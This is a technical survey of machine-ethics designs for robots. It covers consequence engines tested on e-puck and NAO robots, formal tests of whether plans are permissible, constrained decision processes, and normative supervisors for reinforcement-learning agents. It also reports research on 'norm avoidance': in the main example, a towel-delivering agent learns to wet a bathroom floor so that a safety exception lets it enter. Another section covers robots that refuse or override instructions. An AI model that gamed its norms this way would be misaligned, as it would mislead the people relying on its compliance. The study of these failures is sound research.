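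Because the filter compares the parties in strict order, no amount of damage to robots can outweigh even a small difference in harm to humans. It still adds up the scores within each party, though, and Dennis and colleagues treat all humans as a single party so that the robot harms as few people as possible. With the example scores, three people hit at low speed total 12 and one person falling into the hole totals 10, so the filter would let one person fall to prevent three low-speed collisions. A designer could fix this by raising the score for a fall to 1,000, or by comparing falls separately before considering collisions.

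### The e-puck trials

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The hole was a 60-centimetre square marked out in software, in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimetres. A second e-puck stood in for the human. It had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it. The ethical robot could not call out or push, but it could rescue the other e-puck by getting in its way, because that e-puck automatically turned away from obstacles.

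These robots' software added weighted scores for closeness to the goal and for danger to each robot, with the weights set so that danger to the "human" dominated. It didn't include the filter described above, which came a year later.

On its own, the ethical robot always avoided the hole. With one proxy human, it diverted the other robot in every run. The group then added a second proxy human, the same distance from the hole as the first. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield gives the counts for this trial:

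| Proxy humans saved | Runs out of 33 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The robot saved at least one proxy human in 19 of 33 runs, or about 58%. The 14 runs in which it saved neither are the most useful result. According to Winfield, the robot clearly had time to save one of them, but it set off towards one, switched to the other almost at once, and reached neither. The engine recalculated twice a second with no memory of its previous choice, and the two rescues scored about the same, so a tiny change in position could reverse the decision. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to the same kind of small variation. When one proxy human happened to start slightly earlier, the engine detected that danger first, and the robot was already on its way when the engine detected the other.

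They had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought such a rule should come from ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable for the choice of whom to rescue. But the robot also had no tendency to stick with a rescue once it had started, and adding one seems much less controversial. Choosing at random and keeping to that choice would probably have turned most of the 14 failures into single rescues.

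A later version, described in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), came close to this. To prevent pointless switching, the ethical layer imposed its best option only if that option's desirability score was at least 0.2 higher than the next best option's. Vanderelst and Winfield did not repeat the trial with two proxy humans, so it is unclear whether the margin would have stopped the dithering.

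### Proposing a rescue

The e-puck's host controller gave the engine about 30 possible destinations in a grid around the hole and the goal, and one of them was usually in the other robot's path.

Vanderelst and Winfield cut the list of suggestions to five when they moved to NAO humanoids. Their host controller suggested the two marked locations in the arena and three points along the proxy human's predicted path. The robot intercepted the proxy human as intended, but Dennis and Fisher observe that the host was by then using ethical considerations to choose its suggestions. With an ordinary controller in its place, the robot would no longer rescue the proxy human, even though the ethical layer hadn't changed.

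Jaeeun Shim and Arkin had taken a different approach in a health-care governor that Dennis and Fisher describe. It monitors a conversation between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. The disease often takes away control of the facial muscles, so the caregiver can miss what the patient is feeling, and their relationship suffers. The governor detects cues such as raised voices, and its rules then select a remark or gesture for the robot to make. The robot has no other task for the governor to veto. It acts only when a rule calls for an intervention, and it can make only the interventions its programmers prepared.

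Bremner and colleagues still gave the robot errands, but had the ethical layer generate the rescue actions. Their arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. One NAO robot ran the ethical layer and a second played the human. For example, the human might walk towards A while the robot's errand is to go to B.

The host controller suggests going to A or B, and the simulation module predicts the outcome of each. The module predicts the human's destination by extending the line of travel to the nearest object. It assumes that the human walks straight there, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops when within half a metre of the robot. For each suggestion it reports several separate measurements, including how close the human and the robot each come to danger and how far the robot ends up from its objective.

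The decision module, written as a BDI agent, checks whether every suggestion would let the human get too close to danger. In this case they all would, so the module calls the planner. The planner picks the earliest point on the human's path that the robot can reach in time, and two more points spaced evenly beyond it. The simulation module tests these three points as well, so the decision module has five tasks to compare.

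It compares them two at a time, in the following order, and goes on to the next test only if the two tasks tie:

1. how far the human stays from danger;
2. how near the robot gets to where a human has ordered it to go, if there is an order;
3. how far the robot stays from danger;
4. if the human is already close to danger, how short the robot's walk is, and otherwise how long the robot would be in position before the human arrived.

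The last test covers two practical matters, walking distance and arrival time. A NAO may fall over when it walks, so a short walk is safer, and an early arrival leaves room for errors in the predicted timing.

This is the filter's strict order of priorities, except that each of the first three tests has a threshold, and two tasks that both meet it count as equal on that test. Without thresholds, the robot would ignore an order if doing so kept the human 3.01 metres from danger instead of 3. With them, someone has to decide how much safety is enough. Bremner and colleagues point out that a large threshold for the robot's own danger would make it more inclined to protect itself.

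In the rescue example, the threshold for the human was 1.5 metres from danger. Going to A, B or the farthest interception point would have let the human get closer than that. The two nearer points tied on the first test, and nobody had given an order. The robot went to the nearest one because that kept it farther from danger.

### The NAO trials

Bremner and colleagues report five trials. They recorded every comparison in a log, from which they reconstructed the robot's decisions.

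| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Robot's errand is at A; human stands still | Went to B, protecting itself |
| Human stands still and orders the robot to A | Went to A despite the danger |
| Human walks towards A; robot's errand is at B | Blocked the human, then went to B |
| Human walks towards A after ordering the robot to A | Blocked the human first, then went to A |
| As in the third trial, with the fourth test switched on | Waited in the human's path, then went to B |

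The robot behaved correctly each time, but they describe only one run per situation, which they call representative of several. They give no success rate, and every run used the same arena and two objects. Vanderelst and Winfield had already run the first four situations on NAOs with the earlier software, and plotted five runs of each. Neither group repeated the two-person dilemma that the e-puck had failed to handle.

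The physical trials exposed the software to errors that simulation alone might have hidden. In the first rescue, the robot's estimates of walking time were off, so it reached the human from the side instead of meeting it on its path. It still got there because the layer replanned about once a second. In the last trial, the robot chose a point farther along the path and was already there when the human arrived.

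That improvement depended on both the fourth test and a change to the danger thresholds, which the experimenters reduced from 1.5 metres to 1 metre for that trial so that the extra test would work in such a small arena. In the earlier rescue, the third test had separated the two candidate points, so a fourth test would never have run. With the smaller threshold, both points counted as safe enough for the robot, and waiting time decided between them. Changing the threshold therefore changed which moral consideration determined the robot's choice, although the order of priorities stayed the same.

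A robot may intervene when nobody wants it to. The simulation assumes that the human doesn't know about the danger, and in the fourth trial the robot overrode its order on that basis. But a resident may walk towards an icy balcony knowing that it's icy. Dennis and Fisher discuss a similar case, a person who smokes at home, and suggest that a home-support robot might check that she knows the risks and, if she does, leave her alone. To do this, the robot would have to ask her a question and get an answer, but the NAO's planner could only propose places to stand.

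### When the prediction is wrong

All of these rescues depend on predicting what someone else will do. The strongest evidence that prediction helps is a corridor experiment in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018). An e-puck with a consequence engine had to travel the length of a narrow corridor while five other robots wandered in it. An action counted as safe if it kept every other robot at least 22 centimetres away. According to a Robohub article of the same title, the average "danger ratio" fell from about 20% with simple obstacle avoidance to zero with the engine, but the robot took slightly longer and travelled slightly farther.

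However, the engine's simulator contained the other robots' control programs, running the same code as the real machines. The engine could not predict which way they would wander, but it could predict exactly how they would react to a wall or to each other. No home-care robot will have this advantage, because there is no program that exactly reproduces how a person such as the sister reacts.

The engine did less well when the other robot was also making predictions. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes two robots approaching each other, each with a consequence engine that assumed the other would keep going straight. In four of five runs, they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned the same way into each other's path and took a moment to resolve the conflict. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but it is clear enough that the conflict arose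 because each robot's model of the other left out the other's consequence engine.

Frequent updating corrects many of these errors, as it did for the NAO. For example, the next camera image can correct a wrong estimate of where a person is going. But updating does not help with harms that the simulator never represents. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulating movement is useful for safety but not for judging risks to a person's free will, and is unlikely to be enough for privacy within a small group such as a family and its health workers. A simulator could predict that the robot's camera will capture the resident's sister in the bath, but not whether she would mind the robot repeating to the resident what she had said on the telephone.

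They proposed dividing the work among several specialised reasoners, each collecting evidence about one concern, such as safety or privacy. A central arbiter weighs the reports using explicit rules. Only the safety reasoner needs a physics simulator. They present this design as a plan and acknowledge that it solves none of the problems by itself. Still, it suggests a sensible test for any consequence engine, which is to check whether the simulator produces the facts that each moral belief mentions.

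### Looking one action ahead

The consequence engine can simulate ten seconds into the future, but only with the robot doing the same thing throughout. Blum and colleagues call this depth-only search. The engine can evaluate "go to the kitchen" and "wait here", but it never evaluates "wait until she has passed, then go to the kitchen" as one plan. This often does no harm, because the robot waits, recalculates half a second later, and sets off when the way is clear.

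An action that seems harmless can prevent the robot from taking a later one that it needs. Dennis and colleagues found this when they rebuilt the hole scenario on a grid of 25 squares, with two humans who might walk towards the hole. At the start neither human was in danger, so the filter allowed any action that was safe for the robot, and the robot moved to the far corner to get nearer its goal. When one of the humans then walked towards the hole, the hole was between them and the robot couldn't reach the human in time, even though each of its decisions had been acceptable by the engine's scores.

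Searching through sequences of actions would help, but the time needed grows quickly. The e-puck's simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in half a second it could simulate 30 actions of ten seconds each. Allowing one change of action within the ten seconds turns 30 options into 900, which would take 15 seconds to simulate. Allowing two changes gives 27,000, which would take seven and a half minutes. Modern computers are much faster, but each additional change still multiplies the number of sequences by 30.

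Arkin's governor also evaluates each proposed attack separately, without considering later actions. More recent designs, such as the "dutiful" rescue vehicle by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, give moral rules access to the robot's plan.

### Delay

A prediction must arrive early enough for the robot to act on it. The NAO playing the human walked at about 2 centimetres per second, and the ethical layer updated once a second, so the human moved about 2 centimetres between decisions. A person crossing a room at a metre per second would move a metre in that time, which is two thirds of the safety distance used in most of the trials. The rescuing robot was also about twice as fast as the NAO playing the human, whereas in a real flat the resident may well be faster than the robot.

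The designs save time in different ways. Vanderelst and Winfield kept to a handful of options partly so that the ethical layer wouldn't slow the robot down. In the e-pucks, a separate reflex driven by infrared sensors handled basic collision avoidance without waiting for the engine's output. This division is sensible, but it means that the fastest movements bypass the moral beliefs.

Some decisions are less urgent. Dennis and Fisher note that a governor listening to a patient and a caregiver has more time to reason than one trying to prevent an accident. A home-care robot could likewise take several seconds to decide whether to enter a bathroom, provided it waits outside.

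### When stopping does harm

When the governor refuses an action, it substitutes one that the designer has classed in advance as harmless. This relies on the substitute actually being harmless. Waiting outside a bathroom usually is, and so is holding a drone's fire, at least for the people on the ground.

No single action is always harmless in a home. Suppose the robot is helping the resident out of the bath when her sister comes in to undress, and a privacy rule forbids the robot to stay. Freezing its arms would leave the resident hanging halfway over the edge of the bath, and making it let go and leave would cause her to fall. A robot that stops in a doorway may also block the only way out of a smoky kitchen.

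The consequence engine handles this better because it scores standing still like any other action. Its filter also always keeps at least the least bad action, whereas a governor can reject every action proposed. But this holds only while the engine is running and its simulator models the situation correctly. If the laptop loses its wireless connection while the robot is holding the resident, a simpler mechanism has to take over.

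Later designs still include a last check before the robot acts. In GRACE, a separate module called the Guard enforces the moral module's decisions. Whichever component blocks an action, the designer has to choose a substitute for each kind of task. For the bath lift, it might be "lower her back onto the seat, then turn the camera away". The moral module should test that substitute against its beliefs before the lift begins, while there is still time to call someone else to help.

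## Checking plans for harmful side effects

A module that judges one action at a time can approve every step of a plan that is bad as a whole. Suppose the resident's grandson wants to see the flat, and the resident, who is in the bath, has asked for a towel. Starting a video call to the grandson and delivering the towel are each acceptable. But if the robot starts the call first, the grandson will be watching when it carries the towel into the bathroom. The robot can avoid this embarrassment by delivering the towel before it starts the call.

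Judging steps separately can also block good plans. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, point out that a module weighing the results of each action by itself would forbid any action that makes things temporarily worse, even if a much better outcome depends on it. Such a module would not let the robot wake the resident to get her out of a smoky flat.

The robot can't try every combination because that would take too much computation, which is also why the consequence engine looks only one action ahead. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), an exact search through plans of any length takes 2ⁿ steps for *n* available actions, which is more than a billion steps for 30 actions.

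### Sandewall's procedure

In Sandewall's design, the planner first proposes a few plans, and the module checks only those. It rejects any plan with an unacceptable side effect or sends it back for amendment. To find these side effects, the software has to carry its predictions forward from one step to the next. For example, the effects stored for "deliver towel" don't mention the grandson. To predict that he will see into the bathroom, the software has to keep track of the camera, which has been on since the previous step. The planner can then amend the plan by adding a step that switches the camera off at the bathroom door.

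The planner must also have the right effects stored. A designer who only wants towels delivered will record that opening a door leaves it open, but has no reason to record who can then be seen through it.

Sandewall left open what makes a side effect unacceptable. One could reject any plan that does something bad, accept a bad effect if enough good comes with it, or accept it only if it isn't a means to the robot's goal. Lindner and colleagues turned each of these rules into an exact test.

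### Plans with values attached

Two of them had already worked with Martin Mose Bentzen on HERA, a software library that judges single actions. To judge plans, they started from a standard planning formalism, which describes the world as a set of facts such as "the bedroom is empty". An action has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Some effects occur only if a further condition holds. Events outside the robot's control happen at set times if their preconditions hold. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal is true.

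To this they added a function *u* that gives every action and every fact a number, which is negative for bad, zero for neutral and positive for good. The value of a state *s* is the sum over the facts that are true in it:

*u*(*s*) = Σ *u*(*f*), for every fact *f* that is true in *s*.

The designer rates actions separately from facts, so lying can count as bad even if everything that follows from the lie is good.

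Suppose the robot has to put the resident's tablets on her bedside table while she is undressed in the bedroom. The fact that the tablets are on the table is worth +10, that she has been seen undressed −3, and that she has been frightened −2. All other facts, and all actions, are worth 0.

In plan A, the robot walks in on the resident and puts the tablets down. In plan B, it sounds the smoke alarm. The frightened resident pulls on a dressing gown and hurries out, and the robot carries the tablets into the empty room. Plan A totals 7 and plan B totals 8.

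### Four tests

Lindner and colleagues define the tests as follows, for a plan with actions *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ and final state *s*ₙ.

- The rule-based test, which stands for deontology, permits the plan if *u*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action in it.
- The best-total test, which stands for utilitarianism, permits the plan if *u*(*s*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*s*′) for every state *s*′ that the robot could have reached.
- The do-no-harm test permits the plan if every bad fact in the final state would still be true whichever steps the robot left out.
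- The double-effect test permits the plan if it passes the rule-based test, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal, and *u*(*s*ₙ) > 0.

A bad fact is a means to the goal if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would stop the plan from reaching the goal. To check this, the software replays the altered plan and skips any action whose precondition no longer holds.

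| Test | Plan A: walk in | Plan B: sound the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Permitted | Permitted |
| Best total | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden |

Both plans pass the rule-based test because the designer gave no action a negative value. Rating "sound a false alarm" at −1 would rule out plan B. On the best-total test, plan B scores higher, 8 to 7, and no other combination of these actions scores better. Both plans fail the do-no-harm test because the resident would not have been seen if the robot had not walked in, and would not have been frightened without the alarm.

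The double-effect test checks whether the harm in each plan is a means to the goal or only a side effect. For plan A, the software deletes "she has been seen undressed" from the effects of walking in and replays the plan. The tablets still reach the table, so the harm is only a side effect. For plan B, the software deletes "she has been frightened" from the effects of the alarm and replays the plan, and she stays in the bedroom. The robot's next action requires an empty room, so the software skips it and the tablets never arrive. The fright was therefore a means to the delivery, so the test forbids the plan.

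The same tests give familiar answers to the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to send the tram down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. The best-total test permits both acts and the do-no-harm test forbids both. The double-effect test permits pulling the lever and forbids pushing the man, which matches what many people feel. It forbids the push both because the man's death is a means to saving the others and because the designers had rated pushing as bad in itself.

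Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, express the doctrine in a formal logic. They describe a checking layer that engineers could add to any existing system, including a neural network, as long as the system exposes a few parameters of its model. Lindner and colleagues object that the earlier definition of a means ignores cases where several actions together cause something.

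### What the tests miss

Knocking and waiting until the resident is dressed would be sensible, but the example did not include that action. If the designer adds it, the robot can reach a total of 10 with nobody harmed, and the best-total test then forbids plan B as well as plan A. The double-effect test still permits plan A because it doesn't compare a plan with its alternatives. It would be better for the robot to discard the plans that fail the double-effect test and choose the remaining plan with the highest total, which is to knock and wait.

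Another weakness is that a harm counts only if it is still true in the final state. If plan B ended with the robot calming the resident, and the model then recorded her as no longer frightened, the plan would pass all four tests with a total of 10. The example avoids this by using the fact that she *has been* frightened, which stays true. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding such permanent facts if harm during the plan matters.

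Even then, the designer has to connect the permanent fact to the rest of the model. If one fact represents her present fright, which makes her leave, and a second only records that fright, then deleting the second wouldn't keep her in the room. The double-effect test would therefore treat the recorded harm as a side effect and permit plan B.

The verdict also changes if plan B ends with a "go in" action that works whether or not the room is empty. Without the fright, the robot would walk in on the resident and deliver the tablets anyway, so the fright would no longer count as a means. The robot behaves the same way in both versions of the model. Anyone reviewing a robot's moral beliefs therefore has to review the planner's descriptions of its actions as well.

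### How much computing the tests need

Lindner and colleagues also worked out how hard each test is for a computer in the worst case.

| Test | What the software has to look for | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | A bad action in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | A set of steps whose omission would avoid a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | A set of harmful effects whose deletion would block the goal | co-NP-complete |
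| Best total | Any reachable state with a higher total | PSPACE-complete |

The rule-based test is easy because the software reads through the plan only once. The do-no-harm test is harder because a harm can have more than one cause. Suppose the robot runs the vacuum cleaner and turns on the radio, either of which would have woken the resident. If the robot had skipped only one, she would still have woken, so the software has to replay the plan without both to detect that the robot woke her. It may have to try every combination of steps, which means 1,024 replays for a ten-step plan and over a million for a twenty-step plan.

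Lindner and colleagues use 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, to prove that it is hard to check whether a robot could have avoided harm by leaving out steps of its plan. They turn any such formula into a plan in which each early step sets one variable to true, and leaving the step out keeps that variable false. The robot could have avoided the harm if and only if some set of values satisfies the formula. No known method solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time.

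The double-effect test is in the same class, but it should usually be much quicker, because only the steps that produce a given harm matter. In plan B, only the alarm frightens the resident, so the test needs just one replay.

The best-total test is the most demanding of the four. The proof adds two things to an arbitrary planning problem: an easy action that earns 1 point, and another point that the robot can earn only by solving the original problem. The plan consisting only of the easy action is then permissible exactly if the original problem has no solution. Checking a finished plan can therefore be as hard as finding out whether a plan exists at all. The same holds for a stricter version of do no harm, modelled on Asimov's first law, which also forbids letting a harm happen if some other plan would have prevented it. This version may leave the robot with no permissible plan.

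These results describe the worst case, and they matter less for short errands. A delivery with twelve steps has 4,096 combinations, which an ordinary computer can replay quickly. An afternoon's housework planned as a single sequence would have too many to replay quickly.

### Building the tests into the planner

If a planner keeps proposing plans that the module rejects, the robot may spend a long time doing nothing. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at Lindner's university, evaluates several ways of generating plans that pass the do-no-harm test from the start. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) rewrite the planning problem so that an ordinary planner can find only permissible plans.

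For the rule-based test, they delete the bad actions. For the do-no-harm test, they give each bad fact a marker, which switches on when an action makes the fact true and off when an action makes it false. They then add a condition to the goal that no bad fact may be true with its marker on at the end of the plan. For the best-total test, the software lists the possible final states from the highest total down and runs the planner on each in turn until it finds one that can be reached. With 20 yes-or-no facts, that list has about a million entries.

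The markers greatly reduce the computation needed to check "do no harm". They also handle the vacuum cleaner and the radio without trying combinations, since both actions switch on the marker for "woken". But they use a cruder idea of causing harm, in which a bad fact counts against the plan only if one of the robot's own actions lists it as an effect. If the alarm sends the resident running and she falls on the stairs, the planner will not count the fall unless the designer included it in the description of the alarm.

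Krarup and colleagues use the same methods to answer questions of the form "Why did you do this rather than that?" For example, a resident could ask why the robot walked in rather than knocking. The software builds a second plan that includes the user's suggestion and reports how the two plans differ morally. In their user study, both these comparisons and explanations of the original plan alone helped people understand the robot's principles, though the comparisons worked better in some circumstances.

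### When the robot follows a policy

All these tests assume that the robot can predict what each action will do. In practice, a door may stick, or the resident may come out of the bathroom early. Many robots therefore use a policy, which specifies what to do in every state they might end up in, instead of a fixed sequence of actions.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, a reward for each transition, and the probability of starting in each state. The value *V*^π(*s*) of a policy π is the total reward the robot can expect by following π from state *s*, with later rewards counting for less.

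One could discourage bad behaviour by subtracting points from the reward. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), argue against this, because small changes to the reward can change the behaviour in unexpected ways. They leave the reward alone and add a moral principle ρ, which classifies each complete policy as moral or immoral. The robot's software then has to solve this problem:

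maximise *V*^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) being true.

The paper gives three examples of ρ, each a simplified version of a moral theory. The first, named after divine command theory, lists forbidden states and rules out any action that could lead to them. The second assigns a penalty to each neglected duty and requires the expected total penalty to stay within a tolerance τ. The third allows an action only if a virtuous person has been recorded taking it in the same state.

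All three fit into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Its unknowns are the numbers μ(*s*, *a*), each of which is the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, with later times again counting for less. For a forbidden state *f*, the moral constraint is *T*(*s*, *a*, *f*) · μ(*s*, *a*) = 0 for every state and action.

Under that constraint, the robot may never open a closed door if there is one chance in a thousand that somebody is undressing behind it. In a realistic model of a home, a long enough list of forbidden states could leave the robot with no permissible policy, a situation that Svegliato and colleagues call unrealizable. The tolerance avoids this, but it limits only the average. A tolerance of one intrusion a month allows thirty intrusions in one month if the other twenty-nine months have none.

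### What compliance costs the task

Svegliato and colleagues call the loss in task performance the price of morality. It is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best moral policy:

ψ = max over *s* of |*V*^π\*ρ(*s*) − *V*^π\*(*s*)|.

They measured this loss with a simulated car on three trips through an invented city. Pedestrian traffic was light 80% of the time and heavy otherwise, and on each road the car could drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour below or above it. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the unrestricted policy's value. Since the reward depends on travel time, the percentages correspond roughly to extra time on the road.

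| Moral requirement | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Never speed, and drive slowly when pedestrian traffic is heavy | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Weigh duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Weigh duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Imitate cautious drivers, and avoid highways, the school and the college | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

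The second and fifth rows are identical, although one comes from a list of forbidden states and the other from the example of virtuous drivers. Both lead the car to drive at the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic, so the moral theory behind the constraint makes no difference to pedestrians here.

In the last row, avoiding the school, the college and the highways nearly doubles the cost of the second trip but adds little to the third. A developer could use that figure to ask whether the car needs to avoid the college at night. The percentage isn't enough to decide this, because it measures the loss to the task but not the benefit to the students.

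Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car both by changing the reward and by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance. The car had to average at most one minor violation per trip and never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. With the duties, every expert produced the best permissible policy, in 24 minutes on average. Changing the reward took 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies were either too fast and immoral or slower than necessary.

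The study had only seven participants, and its task favoured the new method. Someone using a tolerance can directly set a limit of "at most one violation on average", whereas someone adjusting rewards has to use trial and error to find a penalty that produces it. Still, households do set limits of this kind, and the experts' mistakes with rewards are easy to make and hard to notice.

In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein extended the approach to principles that depend on a moral community, meaning those whose interests count. In the flat, the designer would have to decide whether the community includes the neighbours who hear the smoke alarm.

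### Supervising a learned policy

The method above requires a complete model with all its probabilities. A robot trained by reinforcement learning may not have one, because it learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues add a separate module to such an agent without changing its training.

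Before each move, the supervisor translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and prohibitions in which one rule can override another. A theorem prover works out which moves the norms forbid, and the agent chooses from the rest. The test was a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which the norms forbid eating ghosts, even though doing so normally earns extra points. Engineers use a similar device, called a shield, to keep learning systems within safety limits.

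However, a supervisor that filters moves one at a time has the weakness described at the start of this section. If edible ghosts approach Pac-Man from both ends of a corridor, every move may lead to eating one, and the supervisor would have had to act before Pac-Man entered the corridor to prevent this.

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) therefore used the supervisor during training. The theorem prover now triggers a punishment when the agent makes a forbidden move, instead of blocking the move. The agent learns to predict future punishments separately from future points, so it can learn to stay out of the corridor. The method worked with every punishment size Neufeld chose. This makes sense if the agent compares punishments before it considers points, because multiplying every punishment by ten doesn't change which move has the lowest total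 expected punishment. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) refined these training techniques, partly because existing methods could handle only some kinds of norms.

Norms about what to do after a violation are among the difficult ones. A robot that has walked in on someone should apologise and leave at once, but this rule must not make walking in acceptable. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) handles such norms, as well as exceptions and deadlines, by attaching a component to the agent that tracks the sequence of events and issues a penalty when the sequence breaks a norm. The agent learns to minimise its penalties.

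More recent work includes probabilities in the norms themselves. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a logic that can express statements such as "the probability of entering an occupied bedroom in the next hour is below 1%". Software can check whether a policy satisfies such a statement by model checking, an automatic search through the ways events could unfold. For a home-care robot, requiring a low probability is more realistic than requiring zero. The method does not yet handle conflicting norms.

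### Learning to get round a norm

An agent that learns from penalties may learn to avoid the penalty without fulfilling the norm's purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing the task as intended. Alcaraz encountered norm avoidance while building a system in which advisers representing different parties, such as the user and the manufacturer, argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. A reinforcement-learning agent then learns from the verdicts.

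Exceptions in a robot's moral beliefs can lead to harmful side effects. Under the bathroom belief, the robot must not enter while someone is inside, unless that person is in danger. A robot that earns points for delivering towels could learn to leave the bathroom floor wet. The next person to use the room would then be in danger of slipping, so the exception would apply and the robot could bring in a towel without violating the belief as written or receiving a penalty.

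Alcaraz proposes ways to prevent this and tests them in settings that differ in three respects: whether the agent or something else brings about the exception, whether the agent could reach its goal without the exception, and whether a second goal would lead it to bring about the exception anyway. Such a second goal makes norm avoidance hard to recognise. For example, a robot told to mop the bathroom will also leave the floor wet, so the wet floor alone doesn't show whether the robot wet it to get in with the towel.

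For a written plan, the double-effect test could distinguish a harm used as a means from one that is only a side effect. If the danger of slipping counts as a harm and the model still records it at the end, the software can delete it and replay the plan. If the robot then fails to deliver the towel, it was using the danger as a means. A learned policy has no list of steps and effects to replay, so the designer would first have to extract a usable model of goals and consequences from it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord similarly require certain parameters before their own layer can check a neural network.

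## Checking goals and human instructions

In Sandewall's design, the module tests a goal against the moral beliefs before the planner starts, which avoids computing plans for forbidden goals. It also catches some wrongs that individual steps don't reveal. For example, the resident might ask the robot to read her a letter that her visiting sister has left in the hall. The robot goes to the hall, picks up envelopes and reads text aloud every day, so a module that checks only those steps may find nothing wrong. But the goal, "the resident has heard her sister's letter", conflicts with a belief that the robot shouldn't read out other people's post.

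A check on a goal can only cover what the goal mentions. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes an imagined case in which a contractor asks a robot for one more floor plank and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. "Bring a plank" is a harmless goal, so only a check on the plan could prevent this.

Jahn and colleagues describe a similar order in GRACE. The moral module first works out which types of action are permissible, and another module then pursues the robot's goals using only those types.

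### Refusing, amending and adding goals

If a goal fails the test, the robot can refuse it, and the letter stays in the hall. It can also amend the goal to "the resident has heard the letter, with her sister's agreement", which gives the planner an acceptable goal. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a robot guiding a visually impaired person who asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing they cannot safely use. The robot immediately proposes another route to the same destination that avoids the crossing. To do this, it has to infer the person's whole plan from an instruction about one turn.

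Sometimes the robot needs a goal that nobody has given it, for instance when the resident falls while the robot is folding towels. Sandewall therefore required the action-suggesting mechanism to be able to produce every action the moral beliefs demand. In a robot that works from goals, the goal-suggesting mechanism must likewise be able to produce every goal they demand. A suitable rule might be "if a person is on the floor and doesn't answer, suggest the goal that someone comes to help". Designers can check for gaps by looking for a rule that would suggest fulfilling each obligation in the module, since an obligation without such a rule has no effect.

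An added goal may displace an instruction. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) describe a nurse robot that is asked for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The robot goes to the patient in distress. Since the request itself was fine, it makes sense for the robot to keep it on its list and bring the water later.

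Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, call an AI agent a "rebel agent" if it can object to or reject goals and plans that others assign to it. Its rebellion is reactive if it responds to a request and proactive if the agent objects unprompted. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing true disobedience with behaviour that only fails to conform. If a robot fails to bring someone a sandwich because its battery is flat, its moral beliefs didn't cause the failure, so a developer counting the module's refusals should exclude it.

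### Conditions for accepting an instruction

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an instruction must meet before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: the robot is physically able to do it.
3. Goal priority and timing: the robot can do it right now.
4. Social role and obligation: the robot's role obliges it to do this.
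5. Normative permissibility: doing it would not violate a norm.

Moral beliefs apply most obviously to the fifth condition, but the fourth can matter just as much. Briggs, Williams and their co-authors imagine a care-home robot that follows a resident to her room because she asks for help there, although its job was to stay available in the common area. Her request was morally acceptable, but the robot did not account for its duties to everyone else.

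For the last two conditions, Briggs and Scheutz give a formal rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

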